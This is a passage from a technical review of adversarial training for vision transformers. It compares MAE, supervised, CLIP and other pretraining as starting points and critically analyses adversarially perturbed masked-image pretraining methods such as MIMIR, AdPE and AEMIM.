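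The recipe may also have favored MAE. Xu and colleagues report that one of Mo and colleagues' main findings was that pretraining on clean images improves robustness after adversarial training. Mo and colleagues' recipe also clips large gradients and uses stochastic gradient descent instead of the Adam optimizer. They trained their ImageNet models for only ten epochs, which is reasonable for a pretrained network but too short for one trained from scratch. Doubling the schedule to 20 epochs doesn't change that much.

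A rough comparison with Mo and colleagues' ViT-B gives no sign that MAE was a better starting point than the pretraining they used. Their network reached 34.62% under AutoAttack and 69.10% on clean images, almost the same as You and colleagues' MAE network, in half as many epochs. The comparison is rough because Mo and colleagues also randomly dropped some gradients according to the network's attention.

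Results on small datasets complicate the account based on epochs. Xu and colleagues adversarially trained a ViT-S on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. It reached 26.17% accuracy under AutoAttack after 300 epochs from random weights, and 50.49% after MAE pretraining and only 100 adversarial epochs. However, CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so 300 epochs amount to 15 million image presentations, fewer than the roughly 26 million in 20 epochs of ImageNet. Xu and colleagues also used 5 million generated images in their CIFAR-10 experiments, and it isn't clear whether the model trained from random weights had access to them. The deciding factor is probably how much the network has learned about images in total, and the number of epochs is a poor measure of this across datasets.

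### The cost of the head start

Comparing networks after the same number of epochs of adversarial training leaves out the time spent on pretraining. Xu and colleagues timed both stages for a ViT-S on ImageNet, using four GPUs. MAE pretraining for 800 epochs took 59.9 hours, and 300 epochs of one-step adversarial training took 46.3 hours. The pretraining therefore took as long as about 390 epochs of one-step adversarial training.

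In their ablation, the MAE network therefore used roughly five times as much total computation as the network that started from random weights. With the same computation, the randomly initialized network could train for almost 500 adversarial epochs. It might well overtake the MAE network, given how much ViTs gain from longer schedules, although one-step training could become unstable over such a long run.

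With stronger attacks, adversarial training can take much longer than MAE pretraining. Ten-step adversarial training of a ViT-B for 300 epochs took 451 hours, against 109 for the pretraining. If starting from MAE weights allowed the adversarial stage to be a third as long, it would save about 300 hours, far more than the pretraining takes. Downloading published MAE weights avoids even the pretraining time. They are a sensible starting point for a team with limited computing power, even if a much longer adversarial run from random weights would produce an equally robust network.

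### Swin and strong augmentation

Architecture could also help explain why SimMIM brought no visible gain in ARES-Bench. Swin computes attention within small windows and merges neighboring patches as it gets deeper, so it already has some of the locality that a plain ViT must learn, which could leave less for pretraining to add. Singh and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since supervised weights helped their convolutional ConvNeXt-T less than their ViT-S. But Liu and colleagues tested SimMIM only on Swin, and the other two ImageNet studies tested MAE only on ViTs, so no ImageNet result separates the effect of the architecture from that of the masking method.

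The training recipe can matter more than the starting weights. Liu and colleagues added common techniques one at a time to the adversarial training of a Swin-S, always starting from random weights.

| Swin-S recipe | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 73.9 | 48.7 |
| + RandAugment | 74.5 | 49.7 |
| + Mixup | 76.4 | 54.9 |
| + label smoothing | 76.9 | 55.4 |
| + weight averaging | 76.6 | 55.6 |

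(Accuracy in percent on 1,000 images, with a budget of 4/255.)

Label smoothing replaces the certain target "this is class A" with a slightly less certain one, and weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights. The four techniques together add 6.9 points. Mixup accounts for 5.2 of them and is the only step whose gain exceeds two unpaired standard errors. The 0.2 points from weight averaging correspond to two images. Liu and colleagues also tried weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, and accuracy fell from 55.4% to 53.7% at the strongest setting. They had expected it to help, as it had in earlier work on smaller datasets.

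They believe these techniques work by preventing the network from overfitting to the attacks it trains on. If so, strong augmentation may provide part of the benefit that pretraining provides elsewhere, leaving less for SimMIM to improve. This is only a conjecture, because none of these studies varied augmentation and initialization together.

Earlier work had found that strong augmentation hurts the adversarial training of ViTs. Bai and colleagues recommended increasing its strength gradually, and Debenedetti and colleagues based their "light recipe" on the choice of augmentation. Xu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest how these findings fit with ARES-Bench. In a run of ordinary length, random crops and flips alone worked best, and phasing in stronger augmentation over ten epochs helped only slightly. With 800 epochs of adversarial training, the full set of strong augmentations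 raised a ViT-B's accuracy under PGD from 60.26% to 62.75%. Strong augmentation makes training harder at first, so the network needs time to benefit from it. On a short schedule, a randomly initialized network trained with strong augmentation has little time to overcome both its random start and the harder training.

The ablation by Xu and colleagues may have put its random start at this disadvantage. Their default ImageNet recipe combines strong augmentation with 100 epochs and the learning-rate decay described earlier, which multiplies the rate by 0.65 for each block further from the output. This decay suits pretrained weights, which need only small changes, but it would leave the lower blocks of a randomly initialized network almost untrained. Xu and colleagues don't mention a different setting for the random start. If they used the default, some of the 4.2-point gain comes from training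 the random start with an unsuitable recipe.

Published results give some grounds for this suspicion. With one attack step and networks of the same size, Bai and colleagues reached 36.6% in 100 epochs, and Debenedetti and colleagues reached 37.9% in 110. Both scores are higher than the 35.6% that Xu and colleagues obtained from MAE weights and the 31.4% they obtained from random weights.

### MAE against supervised weights

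Any decent pretraining might give a ViT a head start, so someone choosing between available networks would want to know whether MAE is a better starting point than supervised pretraining. The ImageNet evidence on this is limited to one comparison on a ViT-S, in which MAE leads by 1.9 points under AutoAttack and by 2.9 points on clean images.

Xu and colleagues pretrained the MAE network themselves for 800 epochs but took the supervised weights from a public library. They therefore compared two particular sets of weights, and a different supervised recipe might have closed the gap. The labels gave the supervised network no extra information in the end, since the adversarial stage used the same labels for every network.

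The 1.9-point difference is small compared with the effect of the training recipe. Singh and colleagues' ViT-S, which started from supervised weights, scored 39.1% after 50 epochs with two attack steps, while Xu and colleagues' MAE-pretrained network scored 35.6% after 100 epochs with one. Supervised pretraining therefore looks better when the best results are compared across papers, even though MAE did better in the only comparison that used the same recipe for both.

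Results with extra labeled data don't show that supervised pretraining is the better starting point either. In ARES-Bench, pretraining Swin-B on the larger ImageNet-21K sped up training but did not measurably improve final robustness. AdvXL, a 2024 project by Wang and colleagues, used much larger datasets for both pretraining and adversarial training. Its ViT-B reached 53.0% accuracy after only 20 final epochs, though this was measured under 20-step PGD instead of AutoAttack. Because the adversarial stage also used more data, the result can't be attributed to the starting weights.

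In Huang and colleagues' comparison of ordinarily fine-tuned networks, MAE was much less robust to PGD than the supervised network, but in the ablation it was at least as good a starting point for adversarial training. Although the networks differ in size, so this isn't a strict reversal, there is no sign that MAE's fragility carries over. Adversarial training changes the weights enough to remove whatever made the network fragile, and it seems to keep the useful visual features.

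### MAE, DINO and CLIP on small datasets

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares more kinds of pretraining under one protocol than any of the ImageNet studies. It covers 40 pretrained networks, including ViT-Bs from MAE, DINO, CLIP and supervised pretraining. The researchers adversarially trained each network on six small datasets: photographs of objects, aircraft, flowers, pets and cars, and aerial images of land. They generated attacks with ten steps of a PGD variant at 4/255 and tuned learning rates and other settings separately for each network.

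Each network went through this with two losses. One was the usual adversarial loss, which trains only on attacked images. The other was TRADES, which trains the network to classify the clean image $x$ correctly and to give the attacked image $x'$ a similar prediction:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, KL measures how far apart the two predictions are, and $\beta$, set to 1 here, controls the balance between the terms.

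The published score is the sum of the accuracies on the six datasets under five test conditions: clean images, common corruptions, and AutoAttack with three ways of measuring a perturbation's size. Dividing the sum by 30 gives the average accuracy.

| Starting weights | Full training, usual loss | Full training, TRADES | Frozen encoder, usual loss | Frozen encoder, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet | 37.7 | 41.7 | 9.8 | 14.5 |
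| Supervised, ImageNet-21K | 29.1 | 30.7 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| MAE | 35.5 | 36.4 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| DINO | 22.1 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| CLIP | 28.5 | 42.8 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

(Average accuracy of ViT-B networks in percent, after 50 epochs.)

With full training, MAE's average score is well above DINO's and somewhat below that of supervised ImageNet weights. The averages cover more than 5,000 test images, so their sampling error is at most about 0.7 points, far less than MAE's lead over DINO. But the average combines clean accuracy, corruptions and several kinds of attack, so it doesn't show which network is most robust under AutoAttack at 4/255.

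MAE performs very poorly when the encoder stays frozen and only a linear classifier trains. It also averages about 5% or less when the whole network trains for five epochs. Its features evidently need to change substantially before they are useful for robust classification, which fits the earlier finding that a simple classifier makes less use of them even on clean images. MAE is a good starting point only if the entire network trains for long enough.

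Whether training is long enough depends on the number of weight updates, and these experiments had very few. The flower dataset has 1,020 training images and the batch size was 1,042, so each epoch was a single update. Fifty epochs on the largest of the six datasets took about 350 updates, while 20 epochs on ImageNet take around 25,000 at a similar batch size. The supervised network's advantage here may reflect how quickly its features adapt, and it could shrink or reverse on a larger dataset, as it did in Xu and colleagues' ablation.

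The tuning is another source of doubt. Every network had the same 140 minutes of computing time to find good settings, so large networks could try fewer of them. Supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21K did much worse than on the smaller ImageNet. A ViT-B already adversarially trained on ImageNet averaged only 25.8% with the usual loss and 30.9% with TRADES, less than the ordinary supervised network. Poor settings could explain these seemingly strange results and part of DINO's deficit.

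CLIP's scores depend heavily on the loss. CLIP scores 7 points below MAE with the usual loss, but more than 6 points above it with TRADES. Liu and colleagues used the usual loss in ARES-Bench, and suggested that CLIP failed there because its image encoder has to be rebuilt once it is separated from the text encoder. The better results with TRADES suggest that the loss was part of the problem, perhaps because the clean-image term in TRADES helps to preserve what CLIP has learned. MAE's scores hardly change with the loss, so it is the safer choice of the two when there's no time to test both.

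CLIP isn't representative of contrastive pretraining in general. A good or bad result could come from its captions or from a training set at least hundreds of times larger than ImageNet, so the result gives little indication of how MoCo v3 would do.

EVA-02, another masked model in the same benchmark, did far better than MAE. It predicts the features of a CLIP-type network at the hidden patches instead of their pixels. Its base-sized version averaged 43.9% with the usual loss and 58.7% with TRADES, which put it among the ten best of the 80 combinations of network and loss. EVA-02 also has a modified architecture, smaller patches and more pretraining data than MAE, so the prediction target may not be the only reason it did better. Still, its results show that a network with masked pretraining can be an excellent starting point. The best result, 66.0%, came from a ConvNeXt-B with supervised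 pretraining on ImageNet-21K.

### Comparisons still missing

None of these studies trains BEiT or MoCo v3 adversarially. DINO is tested only on the small datasets, and no study tests MAE and SimMIM on the same architecture. The studies therefore don't repeat, with adversarial training, the comparison Huang and colleagues made when they attacked five networks after ordinary fine-tuning. MoCo v3 was more robust in that comparison, but it remains unknown whether it would have any advantage as a starting point for adversarial training.

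There is some reason to doubt that it would. Çağatan and colleagues found that self-supervised networks were more robust than a supervised one when the encoder stayed frozen, but that ordinary fine-tuning narrowed the difference considerably. Adversarial training usually changes the weights at least as much as ordinary fine-tuning does, so it may narrow the difference too. This is an extrapolation, because their study included no adversarial training.

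A direct test would start the same ViT-B architecture from random, supervised, MAE, BEiT, MoCo v3 and DINO weights. All pretraining would use only ImageNet, including the training of BEiT's tokenizer. Each network would then be adversarially trained in the same way for 50, 100 and 300 epochs, with the learning rate tuned separately for each starting point. The longest schedule would show whether pretraining raises a ViT's final robustness or only helps it reach the same robustness sooner.

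The number of test images would matter as much as the design. Suppose two of the networks disagree on 15% of the images and their accuracies differ by one point. In a paired test, that gap would be 1.8 standard errors with 5,000 images, which isn't quite convincing, and 5.8 with all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

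## Experiments that add adversarial perturbations to reconstruction

MAE pretraining is a helpful starting point for adversarial training even though it uses no adversarial examples. Several groups have therefore added adversarial perturbations to the visible patches during pretraining and trained the network to reconstruct the clean image. The resulting ViTs are somewhat more robust, provided they are then adversarially fine-tuned. But much of the improvement in the headline comparisons comes from ordinary MAE pretraining, and the perturbations usually add only a few points.

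### MIMIR step by step

Xu and colleagues have tested this idea most thoroughly. Their method, MIMIR, hides 75% of the patches, as MAE does, and repeats five steps for each batch of images:

1. Add small random changes to the visible patches.
2. Reconstruct the image and measure the squared error.
3. Move each visible color value in whichever direction raises that error, within a budget of 8/255.
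4. Encode the perturbed patches into features $z$, and decode these into a new reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
5. Update the encoder and decoder to bring $\hat{x}$ closer to the clean image $x$, and to make $z$ depend less on the perturbed input.

In symbols, the attack finds

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|\hat{x}(x+\delta)-x\|_2^2,$$

and training then minimizes

$$\|\hat{x}(x+\delta^{*})-x\|_2^2+\lambda\, I(x+\delta^{*},z).$$

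The attack is one-step PGD with the reconstruction error in place of the classification loss. It perturbs only the visible patches because the encoder never receives the hidden ones.

The last term is the penalty. $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and the hope is that features which reveal less about the perturbed input will carry less of the perturbation. Mutual information is hard to estimate for images, so Xu and colleagues substitute HSIC, the measure inside centered kernel alignment:

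$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{N^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_x H K_z H).$$

Here $N$ is the number of images in the batch. Each entry of $K_x$ is close to 1 if two perturbed images are similar and close to 0 if they are not. $K_z$ measures the similarity of their features in the same way, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The penalty is large when images that resemble each other also have features that resemble each other. Its weight $\lambda$ is 0.00001.

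After 800 epochs, Xu and colleagues discard the decoder, attach a new classification layer and train the whole network adversarially. The resulting classifier is an ordinary ViT with no extra component at test time.

### Leaving out the penalty

Xu and Picek (2023), two of the same researchers, presented a version without the penalty, called Adv-MAE, in *Poster: Boosting Adversarial Robustness by Adversarial Pre-training*. Compared with non-adversarial pretraining, Adv-MAE improved accuracy under attack after adversarial fine-tuning by 3.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy rose more, by 4.94 and 1.74 points, which suggests that the harder reconstruction task produced better features in general.

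Huang and colleagues tried nearly the same method, which they called adversarial BERT pretraining. Their attack takes four gradient steps on the visible patches, and the network again reconstructs clean pixels. The important difference is that they fine-tuned on clean images only.

| Dataset and budget | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 83.7 (+0.1) | 8.4 (+6.5) | 7.2 (+1.3) | 0.0 (0.0) |
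| Textures (DTD), 4/255 | 70.4 (−2.0) | 41.9 (+2.5) | 37.5 (−5.9) | 9.1 (+3.9) |
| Birds (CUB200), 4/255 | 78.0 (−3.8) | 24.3 (+6.5) | 35.8 (+12.4) | 5.4 (+5.2) |

(Accuracy in percent after adversarial BERT pretraining, with the change from ordinary MAE in brackets. The budgets apply to PGD and AutoAttack.)

Accuracy under PGD on ImageNet rises from 1.9% to 8.4%, but the network still misclassifies essentially every image under AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack generate perturbations differently from PGD. This explanation is weak for AutoAttack, which begins with two improved versions of PGD. Plain PGD probably failed to find many of the adversarial examples.

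They also say clean accuracy improved, but a gain of 0.1 points is too small to support that, and clean accuracy fell on the texture and bird datasets. Their other modification of MAE, the added perceptual loss, did better on ImageNet under every attack, including AutoAttack. It needs no attack during pretraining, so it looks like the better choice for someone who plans to fine-tune normally.

### MIMIR against other robust classifiers

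Xu and colleagues compare MIMIR mainly with Singh and colleagues' ImageNet models, which start from supervised weights, and with Liu and colleagues' Swin models. All scores come from AutoAttack at 4/255 on RobustBench's 5,000 images.

| Network | Comparison: clean | Comparison: AutoAttack | MIMIR: clean | MIMIR: AutoAttack | Difference under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 69.22 | 44.04 | 71.00 | 46.10 | +2.06 |
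| ViT-B | 74.10 | 50.30 | 76.32 | 54.28 | +3.98 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 72.56 | 48.08 | 72.72 | 48.44 | +0.36 |
| ViT-S, stem also pretrained | 72.56 | 48.08 | 73.02 | 48.09 | +0.01 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 76.30 | 54.66 | 76.72 | 54.04 | −0.62 |
| ViT-B, stem also pretrained | 76.30 | 54.66 | 76.32 | 55.08 | +0.42 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.40 | 48.60 | 72.50 | 48.76 | +0.16 |
| Swin-B | 76.16 | 56.16 | 76.62 | 55.90 | −0.26 |
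| Swin-L | 78.92 | 59.56 | 78.62 | 59.68 | +0.12 |

(Accuracy in percent. A convolutional stem replaces the linear map that turns patches into tokens with a few convolutional layers.)

Both groups trained their plain ViTs adversarially for 300 epochs with two steps of APGD, the PGD variant in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. MIMIR's 4-point lead with ViT-B is about four unpaired standard errors, and its 2-point lead with ViT-S is about two, so MIMIR's ViTs are more robust than Singh and colleagues' ViTs. It is unclear how much of this comes from the perturbations, because the comparison also includes every other difference between MIMIR and supervised pretraining. In Xu and colleagues' ablation, ordinary MAE weights beat supervised weights by 1.9 points, which alone could account for nearly all of the ViT-S lead.

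For every other architecture, the difference is less than 0.7 points in either direction, well within sampling error. The Swin results are a little better than they look, because MIMIR's Swin-B had 150 epochs of adversarial training and its Swin-L had 100, while Liu and colleagues' models had 300. MIMIR may therefore have saved time on the Swin models without improving the final result.

Adding the convolutional stem to Singh and colleagues' ViT-B raised robust accuracy from 50.30% to 54.66%, slightly more than MIMIR achieved on the plain ViT-B. On ViT-S, the stem added 4 points and MIMIR added 2. Combining the two produced almost no further gain, which suggests that their improvements are not independent. Perhaps both give the network an early representation of local structure that a plain ViT lacks. Swin and ConvNeXt have this built in, which would explain why MIMIR improves them so little.

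Xu and colleagues call their ImageNet results state of the art. This holds for plain ViTs of these two sizes in their comparison, which includes work up to 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), the AdvXL project, extended adversarial training far beyond that scale, to networks with a billion parameters and to more than a billion images.

MIMIR's lead over Singh and colleagues' models also extends to threats outside the training budget. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 2, MIMIR scored 49.1% against 37.5% for ViT-S, and 56.7% against 52.1% for ViT-B. On ImageNet-C it led by about 3 points at both sizes, though some of that lead must reflect its higher clean accuracy. The 11.6-point lead for ViT-S under ℓ2 attacks is oddly large compared with the 2-point lead at 4/255, and the paper does not explain it.

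### What each ingredient adds

Xu and colleagues tested the components on CIFAR-10 by adding them one at a time. They pretrained ViT-T, which is smaller than ViT-S, for 800 epochs, then gave it 50 epochs of ten-step adversarial training.

| Pretraining | Clean | PGD | Share of correct images that survive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 69.02 | 42.31 | 61.3 |
| MAE with adversarial inputs, ten steps | 73.96 | 45.77 | 61.9 |
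| MAE with adversarial inputs, one step | 74.69 | 46.28 | 62.0 |
| MIMIR (one step, with penalty) | 76.30 | 47.60 | 62.4 |

(In percent. The last column divides PGD accuracy by clean accuracy.)

Adversarial inputs add 4.0 points of accuracy under PGD, and the penalty adds another 1.3. A stronger attack during pretraining doesn't help, so the method can use the one-step version, which takes less compute. The last column shows that the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack hardly changes. Nearly all of the improvement comes from classifying more images correctly before the attack. This is still useful, since adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, but it is more consistent with a harder pretraining task than with an encoder that has learned to filter out attacks.

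These runs used MAE's default fine-tuning learning rate, which is too low for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Increasing it twentyfold raised the MIMIR network's clean accuracy from 76.3% to 85.6%, and an even higher rate brought its PGD accuracy to 50.4%. Tuning the learning rate therefore improved accuracy about twice as much as adding the penalty did.

With longer fine-tuning and a higher default learning rate, MIMIR still beat MAE under AutoAttack on all six networks that Xu and colleagues tried. Accuracy rose from 44.3% with MAE to 53.0% with MIMIR on ViT-T, from 50.5% to 53.2% on ViT-S, and from 52.4% to 54.6% on ViT-B. On ConViT, a ViT with some built-in preference for local patterns, the gains were 3.9 points at the smallest size and 1.4 at each of the two larger ones. This comparison is the best evidence that perturbing the input helps, because the pretraining method is the only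 intended difference. A comparison with random weights would be misleading, because MIMIR raised ViT-S from 26.2% to 53.2%, and MAE alone supplies 24 of those 27 points.

The gain on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the plain ViTs get larger, but on ImageNet MIMIR's lead over Singh and colleagues is larger for ViT-B than for ViT-S. So much of the ViT-B result may come from masked pretraining or Xu and colleagues' recipe, and less from the adversarial inputs. A ViT-B with ordinary MAE pretraining and the same 300 epochs of fine-tuning would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

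The penalty's benefit is uncertain. Xu and colleagues tried two estimators of mutual information at three weights each, and only two of the six combinations had higher accuracy under PGD than using no penalty. The reported 47.60% is the best of the six, so it is likely to overstate the benefit. At the chosen weight, the penalty adds at most 0.00001 to the loss, because HSIC can't exceed 1 with the similarity measure they use. It may still have an effect, since a weight a hundred times larger cut clean accuracy to 69.6%. Accuracy under PGD had a standard deviation of only 0.04 points across three runs with a ViT-S on CIFAR-10, so a gain of 1.3 points is probably more than chance, unless those runs shared one pretrained encoder.

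### Catastrophic overfitting

The corresponding ImageNet experiment went wrong, but its results were informative. Xu and colleagues pretrained a ViT-S with each method for 800 epochs and varied the adversarial fine-tuning.

| Pretraining | Adversarial fine-tuning | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | one-step PGD, 100 epochs | 69.98 | 35.64 |
| MAE with adversarial inputs | one-step PGD, 100 epochs | 68.24 | 19.32 |
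| MAE with adversarial inputs | two-step PGD, 100 epochs | 69.96 | 36.90 |
| MIMIR | one-step PGD, 100 epochs | 71.02 | 37.22 |
| MIMIR | two-step PGD, 100 epochs | 70.78 | 38.16 |
| MIMIR | two-step APGD, 100 epochs | 68.78 | 42.86 |
| MIMIR | two-step APGD, 300 epochs | 71.00 | 46.10 |

(Accuracy in percent, with a budget of 4/255.)

Without the penalty, robust accuracy fell sharply to 19.32%, while clean accuracy dropped only slightly. Xu and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic overfitting, a failure of one-step adversarial training in which the network learns to resist the training attack without becoming robust.

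A one-step attack measures the slope of the loss at the original image and jumps straight to the edge of the perturbation budget. If the loss peaks halfway there and falls again by the edge, the jump passes over the peak and produces a harmless image, which the network classifies correctly. Training on that image does not correct the weakness and can even favor making the loss surface more curved. An attack with smaller steps would stop near the peak and succeed. The collapse in robustness tends to be sudden, and someone who watches only the one-step training loss may mistake it for progress. Taking two steps usually helps because the attack measures the slope again partway and can change direction.

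With two steps, the network without the penalty recovered to 36.90%. The fine-tuning therefore caused the failure, and the score of 19.32% isn't evidence that adversarial inputs harm the encoder. The table also doesn't show that the penalty prevents catastrophic overfitting. MIMIR avoided it, but catastrophic overfitting occurs unpredictably, and a single run of each method can't distinguish a protective effect from luck.

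Because of the collapse, the ImageNet ablation does not isolate the effect of adversarial inputs. The networks without the penalty have a valid result only for two-step fine-tuning, and plain MAE has one only for one-step fine-tuning. The second step raised MIMIR's result by 0.94 points. If it helped MAE equally, MAE would reach about 36.6%, and the adversarial inputs would account for 0.3 points of MIMIR's advantage and the penalty for 1.3. This split is a guess, given sampling errors of around a point. MIMIR's total advantage over MAE, 1.6 points with identical fine-tuning, is more reliable. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial inputs mattered more.

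The changes to fine-tuning in the lower half of the table raised robust accuracy by 8.9 points, more than five times what MIMIR added to MAE. Switching from PGD to APGD added 4.7 points, tripling the number of epochs added 3.2, and the second attack step added the rest.

### Ordinary fine-tuning removes the benefit

If adversarial pretraining made the encoder itself robust, some of that robustness might survive fine-tuning on clean images. Xu and colleagues tested this with a ViT-S. After 50 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, the network pretrained with MIMIR had 0.18% accuracy under PGD, and the one pretrained with MAE had 0.05%. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 0.28% and 0.29%, respectively. On Tiny-ImageNet, the MIMIR network had 0% accuracy.

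The MIMIR network on ImageNet was no better after only five epochs, at 0.20%, which rules out long training as the cause. Xu and colleagues point out that pretraining never involves the classification layer and that training on clean images encourages a network to use fragile features. Either could explain the result. The test doesn't show whether the encoder was robust before fine-tuning, but attacking a frozen MIMIR encoder would help answer that.

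The large perturbation budget may also hide a difference between MIMIR and MAE. On ImageNet, PGD at 4/255 reduces the accuracy of both methods' networks to almost zero, whereas Huang and colleagues saw a gain from adversarial pretraining at 1/255. An attack at 0.5/255 might show that MIMIR's decision boundaries are slightly further from the images than MAE's.

With ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, MIMIR still modestly raised clean accuracy, from 77.45% to 78.69% for ViT-S and from 82.92% to 83.20% for ViT-B.

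Xu and colleagues nonetheless argue that most of the final robustness comes from pretraining, because five or ten epochs of *adversarial* fine-tuning gave about the same results as 100 epochs. This shows that the encoder adapts quickly, but it could have gained its robustness during fine-tuning, since even five epochs on ImageNet amount to over 6,000 weight updates, all on attacked images.

### Adaptive attacks

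A defense can appear strong because standard attacks don't target its mechanism, so researchers also use adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the defense. Xu and colleagues devised two, each with 100 steps. One adds MIMIR's penalty to the classification loss and searches for perturbations that increase both. The other perturbs the image to move the encoder's features as far as possible from those of the clean image, without using the classifier.

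| CIFAR-10 network | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD with penalty, 100 steps | Feature attack, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConViT-S | 56.35 | 56.20 | 56.16 | 78.52 |
| ViT-S | 56.63 | 56.34 | 56.31 | 78.41 |

(Accuracy in percent at 8/255. The figures for plain 100-step PGD come from a separate test of networks with the same 20-step scores.)

Neither attack is a very informative test. The first gives the penalty the same tiny weight as in pretraining, so it is practically ordinary PGD. Xu and colleagues compare it with 20-step PGD and conclude that the penalty makes the attack slightly stronger, but 100-step PGD without the penalty is almost exactly as strong. The feature attack is far weaker than PGD. When it fails, the features may be stable, or large changes in them may often leave the predicted class unchanged.

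The ImageNet results of these tests are hard to interpret. A ViT-S scores 54.56% under ordinary 20-step PGD, but the paper's repeated runs of what appears to be the same setup average 42.44%. Under the feature attack, the ViT-S scores 72.27%, higher than the 71.58% that the repeated runs achieve on clean images. The two sets of figures probably come from different networks or budgets, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

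Xu and colleagues also plot the loss to rule out gradient masking, and they find that the loss is smooth. However, they plot it against the network's weights, while gradient masking concerns how the loss changes with the image.

The AutoAttack scores are better evidence of MIMIR's robustness than these adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks matter most for defenses that add something unusual at test time, such as random noise or a step that cleans the image. MIMIR's final model is a standard ViT that has gone through standard adversarial training, and AutoAttack evaluates this kind of classifier well.

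### The price of 800 more epochs

On four GPUs, MIMIR's 800 epochs of ImageNet pretraining took 61.2 hours for ViT-S and 113.3 hours for ViT-B. These times are only 2% and 4% longer than MAE's, a surprisingly small increase given that the attack needs an additional forward and backward pass for each batch. On CIFAR-10, the overhead for ViT-S was 14%. The overhead may have been smaller on ImageNet because loading and preparing its larger images limited the speed, leaving the GPUs partly idle.

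For someone who already has MAE weights, the whole pretraining run is extra training time. Based on Xu and colleagues' timings for one-step and ten-step training, 300 epochs with two steps would take about 62 hours for ViT-S and 150 for ViT-B. Pretraining from scratch therefore roughly doubles the total time for ViT-S and increases it by three quarters for ViT-B.

Shorter fine-tuning can offset the added pretraining time. After 100 epochs with two-step APGD, the MIMIR ViT-B reached 51.9%, 1.6 points above the 50.3% that Singh and colleagues obtained in 300. The total time was similar. By the same estimate, MIMIR took around 163 hours, compared with 150 for the longer run, excluding that run's supervised pretraining. Ordinary MAE pretraining might have done nearly as well, but there is no such run to compare. Xu and colleagues add that one pretrained encoder can be reused for many fine-tuning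 runs, which spreads the pretraining time across them.

### Attacks that aim at clean accuracy

Other groups have put adversaries into masked pretraining mainly to produce better features for ordinary tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AdPE*, leave the pixels alone and perturb the position vectors that mark where each hidden patch belongs. This makes it harder for the network to fill a gap by copying from the patches around it:

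$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|a\|\le\epsilon}\; L\big(\{p_i+a\}_{i\in M};\,\theta\big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the position vector of hidden patch $i$, and all the hidden patches share one perturbation $a$. Qi and Shah call the perturbation "memory-based" because it carries over from one batch to the next, unlike a pixel attack, which starts over on every image. Updating it together with the weights adds less than 1.5% to training time. A second version, which shifts the patches' coordinates instead of their position vectors, worked slightly better.

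With ViT-B, AdPE reached 84.4% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, compared with 83.6% for MAE. The adversarial perturbation accounted for only about 0.2 points of that gain, raising accuracy from 84.17% to 84.36%. Training on several small crops of each image added about 0.3 points, and encoding the patches' relative positions added another 0.2. Wang and colleagues did not test the finished classifiers against adversarial attacks, so the AdPE results provide no evidence about robustness.

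For comparison, they also perturbed pixels during pretraining, using a one-step attack on the reconstruction error. This lowered clean accuracy from 83.5% to between 82.9% and 83.1%. The drop was about the same with a budget of 0.001 as with 0.1, so the strength of the perturbation can't fully explain it. This result conflicts with MIMIR, where pixel attacks slightly raised clean accuracy.

Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AEMIM*, met a similar difficulty and changed the attack. AEMIM trains on clean and attacked versions of each image together, and both times the network has to reconstruct the clean one. When the attack aimed at the reconstruction error, the error on attacked images fell far below the error on clean images during training. Xiang and colleagues concluded that the network was concentrating on the auxiliary task at the expense of the main one. So they aimed the attack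 at the encoder instead, choosing the perturbed image $x_a$ to maximize

$$\|E(x_a^{m})-E(x^{m})\|_2^2,$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $m$ marks the masked version of an image. The search starts from random noise, because at $x_a = x$ the distance is zero and there is no slope to follow.

AEMIM also gives attacked images their own normalization layers, which rescale features inside the network, because attacked images have features with different statistics. Clean and attacked images share all other weights, and after pretraining the researchers keep only the normalization layers for clean images. In a 300-epoch test with ViT-S, the full method reached 81.4% accuracy on clean images, against 80.9% for MAE. It reached 81.2% without the separate layers and 81.1% with the attack on reconstruction error, which the researchers had rejected, so both variants still outperformed MAE.

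For ViT-B, 800 epochs of AEMIM gave 83.8% accuracy, and 1,600 epochs of MAE, which took slightly less compute, gave 83.6%. When Xiang and colleagues attacked these networks after ordinary fine-tuning, using 20-step PGD at about 0.5/255, AEMIM kept 16.0% accuracy and MAE 11.9%. Like the gain Huang and colleagues found, this one appears under PGD at a tiny budget, with no result for AutoAttack. AEMIM's 16.0% is also well below the 26.2% that a supervised ViT-B kept in Huang and colleagues' test at the same budget, though the two tests aren't strictly comparable.

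It is strange that an attack meant to raise the reconstruction error should end with a lower error than on clean images. Xiang and colleagues blame overly strong regularization, but leaked information seems a likelier cause. Let $r$ be the difference between the predicted and the true hidden pixels, and let $J$ describe how the prediction responds to the visible pixels. The first step of the attack changes the visible pixels by

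$$\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(J^{\top} r).$$

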